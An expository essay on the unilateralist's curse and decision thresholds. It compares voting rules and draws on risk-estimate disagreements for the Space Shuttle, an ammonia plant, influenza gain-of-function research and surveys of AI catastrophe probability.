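Under the unanimity rule, the five judges reject the beneficial action 58% of the time, the same rate at which they wrongly take the harmful one when any of them may act. Twenty judges would reject it 97% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat blocking as the same problem in reverse, since the outcome now depends on the most pessimistic estimate.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" illustrates how one party can block an action with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. A single giantess refuses, and he stays dead. A modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. That argument is, at least in form,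 a claim about the common good, and a government could be honestly mistaken about it. Many vetoes only protect the interests of the country that casts them, and better estimates would not prevent these vetoes.

Wrongly rejecting a proposal and wrongly approving one are symmetric in the arithmetic, but their consequences may differ. A committee that wrongly rejects a proposal can often reconsider it the next year, whereas nobody can recall an organism after releasing it. But people who would have benefited during the delay lose that benefit permanently. A group that chooses unanimity needs to know whether the irreversible harm would come from acting or from waiting.

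A unanimous yes is also less reassuring if the approvals are not independent. *When Consensus Acquits* considers courts in which somebody may have captured the judges. An honest court and a captured one look most alike when every judge votes to convict, so the best rule is to acquit if the vote to convict is unanimous and uphold a conviction if some judges dissent. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, had a rule of this kind. A safety board that has never recorded a dissenting vote deserves some of the same suspicion.

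### Caution inside the estimate

An agency deciding alone can still give a pessimist a veto if it resolves every scientific doubt in favour of the most alarming assumption. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that American regulators estimated cancer risks this way, and that this distorted regulations and might even have left the public less safe.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the risk from a chemical in three steps: how much factories emit, how much people are exposed to and how much cancer that exposure causes. At each step its scientists had to choose among several defensible assumptions, and they usually chose one that gave a high estimate. One standard measure assumed that a person spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. To translate doses from mice to humans, the EPA scaled by surface area, which gives a risk about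 13 times as high as scaling by body weight, although there was little evidence to favour either method.

When an analyst chooses a high value for each factor in a risk, the overestimates multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the analyst sets each at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite an analysis of a dry-cleaning fluid that considered only two possible values for each of three factors. The highest resulting estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, and the agency's usual procedure would have selected the highest.

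The EPA also based its estimates on the most sensitive species tested. The more species researchers tested, the more likely they were to find a very sensitive one, so a chemical could look more dangerous just because they had studied it more. Adding judges has the same effect under a unanimity rule.

Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection is that regulators overstate some risks by a larger factor than others. If the factor were the same for every risk, regulators could still rank the risks correctly. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but the agency overstates A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then appears two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are rival pesticides and the agency bans B, farmers switch to A, which causes more cancer.

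The exaggeration tends to be largest where the science is weakest, because weak science leaves the widest range of defensible assumptions. Nobody could credibly overstate deaths in car accidents by a factor of 100, for example, because the police count them.

Their best example is the EPA's decision in 1985 to reduce the amount of lead in petrol. Critics objected that this would increase the amount of benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated the risk from benzene by studying heavily exposed workers and extrapolating to doses more than a thousand times lower. Its estimate for lead counted only harms that researchers had documented at or near existing levels of exposure, and its figure for deaths from heart disease covered only white men aged 40 to 59. The comparison was therefore heavily biased against reducing lead. The agency went ahead anyway, partly because even the inflated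 estimate for benzene was small (fewer than four cancer cases a year from service stations) and partly because further analysis suggested that benzene emissions would fall. The example therefore shows how cautious assumptions could have led to a bad decision, although they did not in this case. The article's evidence that the government was spending too much on cancer compared with other dangers comes from a separate review of what different regulations cost for each life saved.

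Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend that scientists report how likely each estimate is to be correct, and that policymakers use the average weighted by those probabilities. If there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the worst-case estimate but nearly twice the most likely one, so the worst case still raises the result. A society that especially dreads cancer can spend more to prevent each case, but it should do so openly when it makes the decision, without changing the estimate of how many cases there will be.

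Someone who can act alone also benefits from keeping their risk estimate separate from their threshold, meaning how favourable the estimate must be before they act. They have good reason to be more cautious than their estimate suggests, but if they exaggerate the risk to reflect that caution, neither they nor anyone else will know how much they added. They can instead leave the estimate unchanged and raise the threshold.

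### How high to set the threshold

Under a single-approval rule, an actor's choice changes what the group does only if all the others decline. If someone else is going to release the aerosols anyway, holding back achieves nothing. To find the best threshold, an actor can therefore assume that everyone else has declined and ask what the action is worth in that case. A bidder for an oil lease reasons the same way when they estimate its value on the assumption that every rival bid less.

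Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a simple case. The true values of proposals follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor's estimate is the true value plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. All the actors use the same threshold *T*. At the best *T*, the expected value of the action is zero when one actor's estimate equals *T* and all the others' estimates are below it, so that actor should be indifferent between acting and not acting.

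We can solve the two-actor case almost entirely by hand. Φ(*u*) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below *u*, and φ(*u*) is the height of its bell curve at *u*.

1. The actor's own estimate is *T*. Shrinking it halfway towards the prior gives an expected value of *T*/2. The remaining uncertainty about the true value has a variance of 1/2.
2. The other actor's estimate is the true value plus an error. From the first actor's point of view, it therefore has a mean of *T*/2 and a variance of 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. The chance that it is below *T* is Φ(*u*), where *u* = (*T*/2)/√(3/2) = *T*/√6.
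3. Learning that the other estimate is indeed below *T* lowers the expected value of the action by φ(*u*) / (√6 × Φ(*u*)). This is the standard formula for a bell curve that has lost its upper part.
4. The expected value is zero when the reduction in step 3 equals the *T*/2 from step 1. Replacing *T* with *u*√6 and simplifying gives:

*u* × Φ(*u*) = φ(*u*) / 3

The solution is *u* = 0.22, which makes *T* = 0.54. An actor with an estimate of 0.54 first shrinks it to 0.27, then reduces it to zero because the other actor's estimate is lower.

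With more actors, the calculation needs a computer. Bostrom and colleagues give a threshold of 1 for four actors, and the same method gives 1.13 for five, 1.51 for ten and 1.84 for twenty. The threshold rises quickly at first because even one other person's refusal is substantial evidence, then more slowly because each additional refusal adds less.

If the five judges keep the single-approval rule but adopt the threshold of 1.13, the harmful action goes ahead 8% of the time instead of 58%, and the beneficial one still goes ahead 95% of the time. A majority vote allows the harmful action even less often and the beneficial one more often.

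Across all the proposals in this model, five actors who act on any estimate above zero achieve 53% of the average gain of a group that always knows the true value. The figure is 71% for one named person, 83% for the shared threshold, 88% for a majority vote and 91% for the average of the estimates. The actors can therefore get most of the gain from a vote by raising their thresholds instead.

### What each actor has to know

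The actors don't need to communicate. They don't even need to know who the others are, which could matter if the people able to act are rival governments or anonymous laboratories. But each must know, at least roughly:

- how many others could act
- what proposals of this kind are usually worth
- how large the errors in the estimates are
- whether the errors are independent
- what threshold the others are using.

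Misjudging the number of actors can lead to more harmful actions or fewer beneficial ones. If the five judges each believe that only one other person could act, they use a threshold of 0.54, and the harmful action goes ahead 27% of the time. If they each believe there are twenty actors, the harmful action goes ahead only 1% of the time, but so many of them hold back that the beneficial action goes ahead only 67% of the time. Actors need to adjust less when they share errors. If everyone relies on the same data, other people's refusals add little information to an actor's own estimate, and if the errors are identical, no adjustment is necessary.

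Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could usually carry out this calculation. Human beings only approximate the ideal reasoner it describes, and they can seldom express the value of a real action as a number that can be compared with someone else's. A person deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery will not have an estimate as precise as 0.54. They can still use the direction of the adjustment and the reasons for making it larger or smaller. Someone who finds that many competent people with their own information could have acted but have not should require much stronger evidence before acting than if they were the only person able to act.

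The threshold also works best when everyone uses it. If four judges adopt 1.13 and the fifth still acts on any estimate above zero, the harmful action goes ahead 21% of the time, more often than if one named person had decided alone. With two such holdouts, it goes ahead 33% of the time. The judges who comply still reduce the risk somewhat, but it depends mostly on those who do not.

A careful actor should be even more cautious when its colleagues are careless, because if the action were any good, one of them would almost certainly take it. If the other four would act on any estimate above zero and all four decline, the action is very probably bad. The fifth should then act only if its own estimate is above about 3.3, which would happen in about one in 100 proposals, so in practice it should almost never act. This restraint achieves little, since the harmful action still goes ahead 50% of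 the time instead of 58%.

Once actors who all care about the common good settle on the shared threshold, none has a reason to depart from it. If the others use 1.13, an actor who uses a different number makes the expected result worse. This is no longer true if they care about their own results instead. In their 1984 working paper, Sah and Stiglitz analyse two firms that set their cut-offs separately, each to maximise its own profit. They find that these cut-offs are generally not the best ones for the economy, and call this a selection externality. It follows from their equations that the firms are too lenient, even if both understand the statistics perfectly. A firm that accepts a good project earns the whole profit, even if the other firm would have accepted the same project and the economy gains nothing extra.

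The working paper also shows that the choices of rule and threshold affect each other. Reviewers who know that one approval is enough set a stricter threshold than reviewers who know that a colleague will check their decision. In one of the paper's examples, where errors cannot exceed a fixed size and most proposals are bad, reviewers under single approval set the threshold so high that no bad proposal can pass, and they earn more than reviewers who both have to approve. When thresholds are fixed, however, a high share of bad proposals is a reason to require two approvals.

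This result depends on the errors being limited in size. If they follow a bell curve, any threshold lets a few bad proposals through. With bell curves and a prior centred on zero, unanimity and single approval do equally well if everyone uses the best threshold for the rule in force. The best threshold for unanimity is the negative of the one for single approval, and with five members it is −1.13. A large part of the difference between the two rules therefore comes from people not adjusting their thresholds to the rule.

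### When jurors reason about being decisive

The negative threshold means that a person who holds a veto should sometimes approve an action they judge slightly harmful. Their vote is decisive only when everyone else has approved, and that approval is good evidence in the action's favour. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied this reasoning to juries. They concluded that requiring unanimous verdicts, which is meant to protect innocent defendants, may lead to more convictions of innocent people if jurors reason about when their votes are decisive.

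Suppose the five judges from the table serve on a jury that must be unanimous to convict. Each has evidence that points the right way 84% of the time, and each considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If one juror's evidence points to innocence, that juror's vote matters only when the other four vote to convict, because a single other vote to acquit would free the defendant anyway. Four pieces of evidence for guilt easily outweigh one for innocence, so the juror votes to convict.

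If everyone reasoned this way, they would all vote to convict regardless of the evidence, and their votes would carry no information. In equilibrium, jurors whose evidence points to innocence vote to convict 54% of the time. Four votes for conviction are then exactly strong enough to offset one juror's own evidence of innocence, leaving that juror indifferent between the two votes.

The jury then convicts an innocent defendant 8% of the time and a guilty one 68% of the time. If the jurors had voted according to their evidence, the figures would have been 0.01% and 42%. If half the defendants are guilty, strategic voting raises the share of correct verdicts from 71% to 80%, because the jury convicts many more of the guilty. But it gives up the protection of the innocent that unanimity is supposed to provide, and a simple majority of jurors voting on their evidence would convict fewer of the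 innocent and more of the guilty. With twelve jurors, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant rises to 11%, in line with Feddersen and Pesendorfer's finding that it can increase with the size of the jury.

Sah and Stiglitz had found ten years earlier that committee members have no reason to vote strategically, provided that each approves more than half of good proposals and fewer than half of bad ones. The results differ because committee members in their model can only vote with their evidence or against it, while the jurors can also vote to convict regardless of their evidence, which they do part of the time.

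Part of the damage also comes from assuming that a juror's evidence can only be "guilty" or "innocent". Members with graded estimates can lower their threshold and still reject the proposals that look worst to them. When five members must all approve and each uses the threshold of −1.13, they approve the harmful action 5% of the time and the beneficial one 92% of the time. This is far better than the jury's result, but the rate of wrongful approval is still much higher than the 0.01% that a designer would expect from the table if they assumed that members vote for whatever their own estimates favor.

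Real juries also talk before they vote, and in many courts a split vote leads to a new trial. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds these features to the model and finds general conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. Retrials matter because a lone vote to acquit no longer frees the defendant. If acquittal must be unanimous too, a juror can also be decisive when the other four vote to acquit, so she can no longer assume that everyone else thinks the defendant is guilty.

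Discussion helps only to the extent that people honestly report what they know, and a sponsor who needs a partner's consent may not do so. Li and Xu, in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, study a project that needs the agreement of two parties with different interests. One party tests the project and can lie about the result. They find the tester can do no better than a pass-or-fail test. If several grades all led to a proposal, the tester would always report the most persuasive one, and the partner would stop believing the grades. When a developer conducts its own safety review, this is a reason to agree beforehand on what would count as failure.

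*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory in the laboratory with groups of three and six people, under majority and unanimity rules, with and without discussion. Under the unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. The theory predicted the groups' verdicts less well. A committee that adopts a unanimity rule for safety should therefore expect some members to approve against their own judgement because they trust the others to have checked.

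## How far risk estimates differ in engineering and biology

How much a second signature or a higher threshold helps depends on how widely the judges' estimates differ, and the calculations so far have used invented figures for this spread. Few measured figures exist, because qualified people seldom estimate the same danger separately and publish their answers. They have done so for the Space Shuttle, an ammonia plant and experiments on influenza.

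### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and NASA's management gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

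Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. Feynman also collected four estimates of the chance that the space shuttle's liquid-fuel main engines would make a mission fail. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management said 1 in 100,000. The Marshall and Rocketdyne engineers all knew the engines well, but their estimates differed by a factor of 33.

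Feynman based his own estimate on the engines' test record. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that period. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so another 250,000 seconds would equal 500 missions for one engine. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in that time, or 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Known but unfixed faults would add to this risk.

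Solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's two boosters, had a longer record. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 24. Feynman discounted the early flights of new designs, which brought the rate to perhaps 1 in 50, and thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might get it below 1 in 100. He doubted that the technology could reach 1 in 1,000. With two boosters, the Shuttle's risk from them would be double the rate for one.

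NASA started from the same kind of record but arrived at much lower numbers. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces them to the planned launch of Galileo, a plutonium-powered Jupiter probe, which required a quantitative safety study. The J. H. Wiggins Company, which did the first study, noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 times. The committee overseeing the contract considered those motors out of date. To reflect improvements in design and manufacture, it assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each Shuttle booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 a second contractor, Teledyne, reanalysed the data for the Air Force, found no quantitative justification for the reduction and put the boosters' failure rate at around 1 in 100.

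NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own study in 1985. Its staff assigned a level of likelihood to each possible failure listed on worksheets. They rated a fracture in a booster's casing or joints "remote", which a separate table equated with 1 in 100,000. Hot gas escaping through a booster joint destroyed Challenger the following January. Five weeks later, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a congressional committee that 1 in 1,000 was probably a little pessimistic. He put the actual risk at 1 in 100,000, adding that this was the design objective.

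The main cause of the gap between the estimates was a disagreement about how far a new and carefully built machine could depart from the record of older ones, though managers also had a programme to defend. But NASA's distrust of numerical estimates had some basis in experience. According to IEEE Spectrum, a study the agency commissioned during the Apollo programme put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at less than 5%. Six of the seven landing attempts succeeded. NASA responded by avoiding such studies, so it never collected much of the data that would have improved them.

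After the Challenger accident, a study that the Planning Research Corporation finished for NASA in 1988 put the chance of losing a Shuttle between launch and the release of its payload at 1 in 78, give or take a factor of two. Two decades later, nearly 200 engineers, astronauts, analysts and others had contributed to a much larger model, which combined failure rates for thousands of possible faults. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, gives the model's estimate as 1 in 85 per mission, with a 90% range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. The researchers consider this close to the record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. The comparison is only rough, because the 1 in 85 describes the Shuttle as improved by 2009, while the record includes every earlier version.

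Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the model to re-estimate the risk of earlier flights using everything NASA had since learned. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed the main dangers. It fell substantially only after the two accidents had exposed those dangers, and by the end it was almost ten times lower than at the start. Citing this work, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, put the risk of the first flight, in 1981, at about 1 in 12.

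| Estimate | What it covers | Basis | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiggins, 1979–82 | Loss during launch | Record of other rockets, lowered by the committee | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Teledyne, 1983 | Failure of a booster | Reanalysis of the record | About 1 in 100 |
| Johnson Space Center, 1985 | Fracture of a booster's casing or joints | Engineering judgement | 1 in 100,000 |
| Planning Research Corporation, 1988 | Loss between launch and release of payload | Reassessment after Challenger | 1 in 78 |
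| Hamlin and colleagues, 2009 | Loss at any point in a flight | Detailed model of the improved Shuttle | 1 in 85 |
| Hamlin, 2011 | Loss on the first flight | The model with 30 years of hindsight | 1 in 12 |

The rows don't all describe the same event, which explains some of the differences, but nowhere near a factor of 1,000. If the hindsight figure of 1 in 12 is right, even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was too low by a factor of eight. The closest early prediction was 1 in 35, which Benjamin and colleagues credit to Weatherwax, who co-wrote the Teledyne study. The hindsight figure may be somewhat high, because it implies only a 12% chance of completing the 24 safe flights before Challenger. Management's figure is much harder to defend, because if it were correct, the chance of losing two Shuttles in 129 flights would have been less than one in a million.

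Careful analysis would not have closed the gap in 1986. To estimate what a detailed study could have found before the accidents, Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model what NASA had learned from them. Just before Challenger, the real risk was about five times what such a study would have reported, and before the 87th flight it was still about three times as high. Some of the missing risk came from interactions that nobody was looking for. For example, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the fuel tank, more debris began to hit the Shuttle during launch. This raised the total risk by about 80%, and foam from the tank later destroyed Columbia.

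### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

The Shuttle estimates differed partly because people judged the risk differently and partly because they wanted different things to be true. The European ASSURANCE project, run from 1998 to 2001, comes closer to isolating differences in judgement. Seven teams from safety agencies, research institutes, a university and a consultancy each analysed the same ammonia store, and none had a stake in whether it passed. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results.

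The plant was real, but its neighbourhood was invented to keep its identity secret. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a loading station for trucks. The teams received the same documents, visited the site once and shared the answers to one another's questions. Then each used its own methods to estimate how often accidents would happen, how far the gas would spread and how many people it would kill.

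An earlier exercise of the same kind, between 1988 and 1990, involved 11 teams. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, say that its final results differed very widely but that it could not establish why in enough detail. The organisers of the new project therefore asked every team to assess an agreed set of 11 accidents, and compared the components of each estimate as well as the final result.

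Six teams calculated accident frequencies. The seventh gave no frequencies, but counted how many independent failures would have to occur before an accident could happen. In the first round, the highest frequency for a given accident was often hundreds or thousands of times the lowest. Much of this difference came from mundane differences in what the teams had included or assumed. For one pipe, the length included ranged from 10 to 1,000 metres. Some teams assumed that pipes were always in use, and others that they were idle for most of the year.

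The organisers then fixed the length of each pipe, its hours of use and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. The table gives the results for six of the accidents.

| Accident | Lowest estimate, once in | Highest estimate, once in | Ratio | Ratio in first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of 10-inch pipe | 1.3 million years | 217,000 years | 6 | 20,000 |
| Major leak from 8-inch feed pipe | 5.6 million years | 217,000 years | 26 | 42 |
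| Rupture of 4-inch distribution pipe | 2.9 million years | 67,000 years | 44 | 6,800 |
| Failure of ship unloading arm | 77,000 years | 125 years | 615 | 1,400 |
| Catastrophic rupture of truck tank | 670 million years | 213,000 years | 3,100 | 150 |
| Failure of truck unloading arm | 6.7 million years | 480 years | 14,000 | 25,000 |

Agreeing on the facts of the plant removed most of the disagreement about two of the pipes but much less of the disagreement about the unloading arms, and the estimates for the truck tank moved further apart. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining differences as basically a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck arm. That range fits most of the pipes and tanks, but their figures show larger differences for the ship arm and the truck tank.

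Several of the remaining causes were choices that don't show in the final number. The teams took failure rates from different databases, or different rates from the same one. Only some multiplied the rate by a correction for vibration and corrosion. They also disagreed about which causes of failure to include, and this produced the largest gap in the table. One team divided the failure of the truck arm into four possibilities: the arm breaks, the truck moves off while still connected, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flange badly. Published failure rates existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total of once in 480 years.

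Lauridsen and colleagues call that estimate exceptionally pessimistic and note that without it the range would shrink to between a factor of 10 and a factor of 100. The estimate may well have been too high, but trucks do drive away with hoses attached, and an estimate that omits such events because no database covers them will be too low. Discarding the outlier would make the teams look more reliable, but it would not improve the accuracy of the remaining estimates.

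The teams' estimates of the consequences differed less than their estimates of the frequencies, but some gaps were still very large. The teams disagreed about what "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank meant. Some assumed the whole tank would vanish and release its contents into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank would break but the concrete wall around it would hold, and one team modelled the loss of 40% of the roof. Estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate if a ship's tank spilled onto water ranged from 8% to 60%. Estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill 1% of people in the least favourable weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

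Models of how ammonia disperses can be checked against measurements from field trials, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE 2022) presented such a comparison. In one class of models, some predictions agreed well with the measurements, but outliers widened the overall spread in concentration to between a factor of 10 and a factor of 100.

Planners use the final results to decide where people may live. Under the Dutch rules of the time, a new plant could not expose a neighbour to a risk of death above one in a million a year. Among the five teams with comparable results, the estimated distance at which the risk fell to that level ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. This factor of two is surprisingly small given the disagreements behind it, and it arises partly because a large difference in the frequency of an accident moves a boundary on a map only a modest distance. Estimates of how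 many people a single accident might kill at a frequency of once in 100,000 years differed by a factor of 100, from 20 to 2,000.

The teams that calculated frequencies also agreed fairly well about which accidents were most likely, and were unanimous about the least likely. A plant manager deciding what to inspect first could therefore have hired almost any of them. But deciding whether to build the plant at all requires an estimate of the absolute risk, which would have depended heavily on the team hired.

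### Influenza viruses made more transmissible

Rocket and chemical engineers can count past failures, such as exploded boosters and broken pipes, but nobody has a comparable record of pandemics started by influenza experiments. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed between ferrets through the air. Supporters said the research would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in nature. Critics feared the virus would infect a laboratory worker and escape.

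In a 2014 article in the journal *mBio*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk of such work by multiplying three factors.

1. **A worker becomes infected.** American high-containment laboratories had reported four infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous pathogens. This gives at least 0.2% per laboratory-year.
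2. **The infection spreads widely.** Models of outbreaks gave a chance of between 5% and 60%. Multiplying this by the first factor gives a risk of a pandemic of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.
3. **People die.** The toll depends mainly on how lethal the virus would be in humans, about which little was known. Including it gave between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for every laboratory-year.

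Fouchier replied in the same journal in 2015. He objected that the four infections involved bacteria or fungi, not viruses, and that an average over many laboratories was a poor guide to the risk at his own. His staff were vaccinated and worked with extra physical containment and protective equipment, and the laboratory had plans to use antiviral drugs and quarantine after an accident. Allowing for these measures, he estimated that an outbreak would start from his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

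The lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range amounts to one pandemic in 10,000 laboratory-years, which is more than three million times Fouchier's estimate. The gap comes from different estimates of the chance of infection and onward spread, and above all from disagreement about how much each safeguard reduces the risk. It does not include any disagreement about how many people would die. A small part of the gap arises because Lipsitch and Inglesby were assessing a kind of research that many laboratories might take up, while Fouchier was assessing a single laboratory.

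In a published response, Lipsitch and Inglesby rejected his risk estimate as unrealistically low. The interval it gives is more than twice the age of the universe, and few human activities have a failure rate that anyone could know to be that small. Multiplying together the protection from each safeguard is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and a single mistake can get past several at once. In 2014 it emerged that the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had sent another laboratory a sample of a relatively mild bird flu that was contaminated with H5N1. Vaccination, masks and quarantine are much less useful to people who don't know which virus they are handling.

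The American government later commissioned a long assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which reported in 2016. It mostly compared the risks of different types of experiment and avoided absolute probabilities, because there was too little data on human error in laboratories. That was defensible, but it did not settle the original dispute, since a comparison can show which of two experiments is more dangerous without showing whether either is worth doing.

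### Ranges that are too narrow

Anyone deciding how much to raise their threshold needs to know how large their errors are likely to be, and experts tend to underestimate this. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to check. Before a panel of experts estimates an unknown risk, he asks them questions from their field whose answers he already has or will soon get. For each question, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss about one time in ten. In the panels that Cooke and his colleagues have collected, on subjects from nuclear safety to volcanoes, most experts' ranges miss considerably more often.

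Teams of engineers have also underestimated the uncertainty in their estimates. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an early European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team gave a best estimate and an error range. The error ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' best estimates. Many teams must therefore have been nearly certain of a figure that equally competent colleagues disagreed with.

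Experts may also all be wrong in the same direction, as Shuttle analysts would have been before Challenger. Benjamin and colleagues look for such a shared error in nuclear power. The first full study of reactor accidents, in the 1970s, predicted that the core of an American commercial reactor would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's commercial reactors have since had three such accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate. Three events are not many, and the study did not cover Soviet reactors. But the reasons for the difference are familiar. The analysis left out the poor control-room instruments that contributed to Three Mile Island, and such studies excluded the kind of human error that set off Chernobyl.

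### From measured spread to wrong approvals

The ammonia teams' estimates are the most usable for the single-approval formula because several teams estimated the same thing from the same facts. The logarithmic version of the formula needs a spread measured in factors of ten, which here is the standard deviation of the second-round estimates for each accident.

For the 11 accidents, the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithms of the estimates ranges from 0.31 for the 10-inch pipe to 1.44 for the truck arm. The median is 0.57, for the 4-inch distribution pipe, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 3.7. The highest estimate for that pipe was 44 times the lowest.

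Suppose that ten organisations can each take an action whose true risk is ten times the break-even probability, so that none of them should. Each asks a different team for an estimate and goes ahead if it comes out below break-even. A team has to underestimate the risk by more than a factor of ten for this to happen. With Φ again standing for the normal curve, the middle spread gives

chance of action = 1 − Φ(1 / 0.57)¹⁰ ≈ 33%

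| Spread, in factors of ten | One team wrongly approves | At least one of ten wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 (10-inch pipe) | under 0.1% | under 1% |
| 0.57 (4-inch distribution pipe) | 4% | 33% |
| 1.44 (truck arm) | 24% | 94% |

A tenfold margin protects the group almost completely when analysts understand the danger as well as they understand a short length of pipe, but hardly at all when their risk estimates depend on guesses about what a truck driver might do.

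The calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, but six estimates per accident are too few to establish this or to give precise standard deviations. The calculation also treats disagreement about one component as disagreement about the whole action, and assumes that each organisation acts on its own estimate without raising its threshold.

The assumption that the teams are right on average is the one most likely to make the result too reassuring. The teams drew on overlapping failure databases, and the true frequencies are unknown. If all ten teams also underestimated the risk by a factor of five, as a detailed Shuttle study would have done just before Challenger, each would need to underestimate it by only a further factor of two for the action to look worthwhile. A single team would then wrongly approve the action 30% of the time, and at least one of the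 ten would do so 97% of the time. The measured spread would be 0.57 with or without this shared error.

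## How far estimates of catastrophe from AI differ

Thousands of people have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. Many call this figure p(doom), but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers, lists human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation among the usual meanings, and notes that there is no standard method for calculating the probability. Each estimate rests on one person's guesses about how fast AI will advance, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond. The estimates therefore differ partly because people are answering different questions and partly because they disagree about the risk.

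### What AI researchers answer

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports the latest results, from a survey answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives the main figures. The team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

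The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3% because some people gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

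If the logarithms of the answers followed a bell curve, those two shares would imply a standard deviation of about 0.6 orders of magnitude, close to the 0.57 for the ammonia plant's distribution pipe. But the two shares describe only the upper half of the answers, so a bell curve fitted to them could badly misjudge how many researchers would say 1% or 0.01%. Those low answers matter most under a rule that lets an action go ahead with a single approval.

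The low response rate makes it hard to generalise from these figures. Worried researchers may be keener to reply, and some sceptics have refused on principle. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws from. The survey does show that about 760 published AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more, but it is much less certain whether most of their colleagues agree.

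### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions every few weeks to a panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a round from May and June 2026, in which panelists were asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, defined as an event in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

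The panel gave separate estimates for two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly and in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, it progresses rapidly and by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the experts' medians with forecasts of the same kind of catastrophe from a tournament the Institute ran in 2022, which did not specify a scenario.

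| Median forecast of a catastrophe from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
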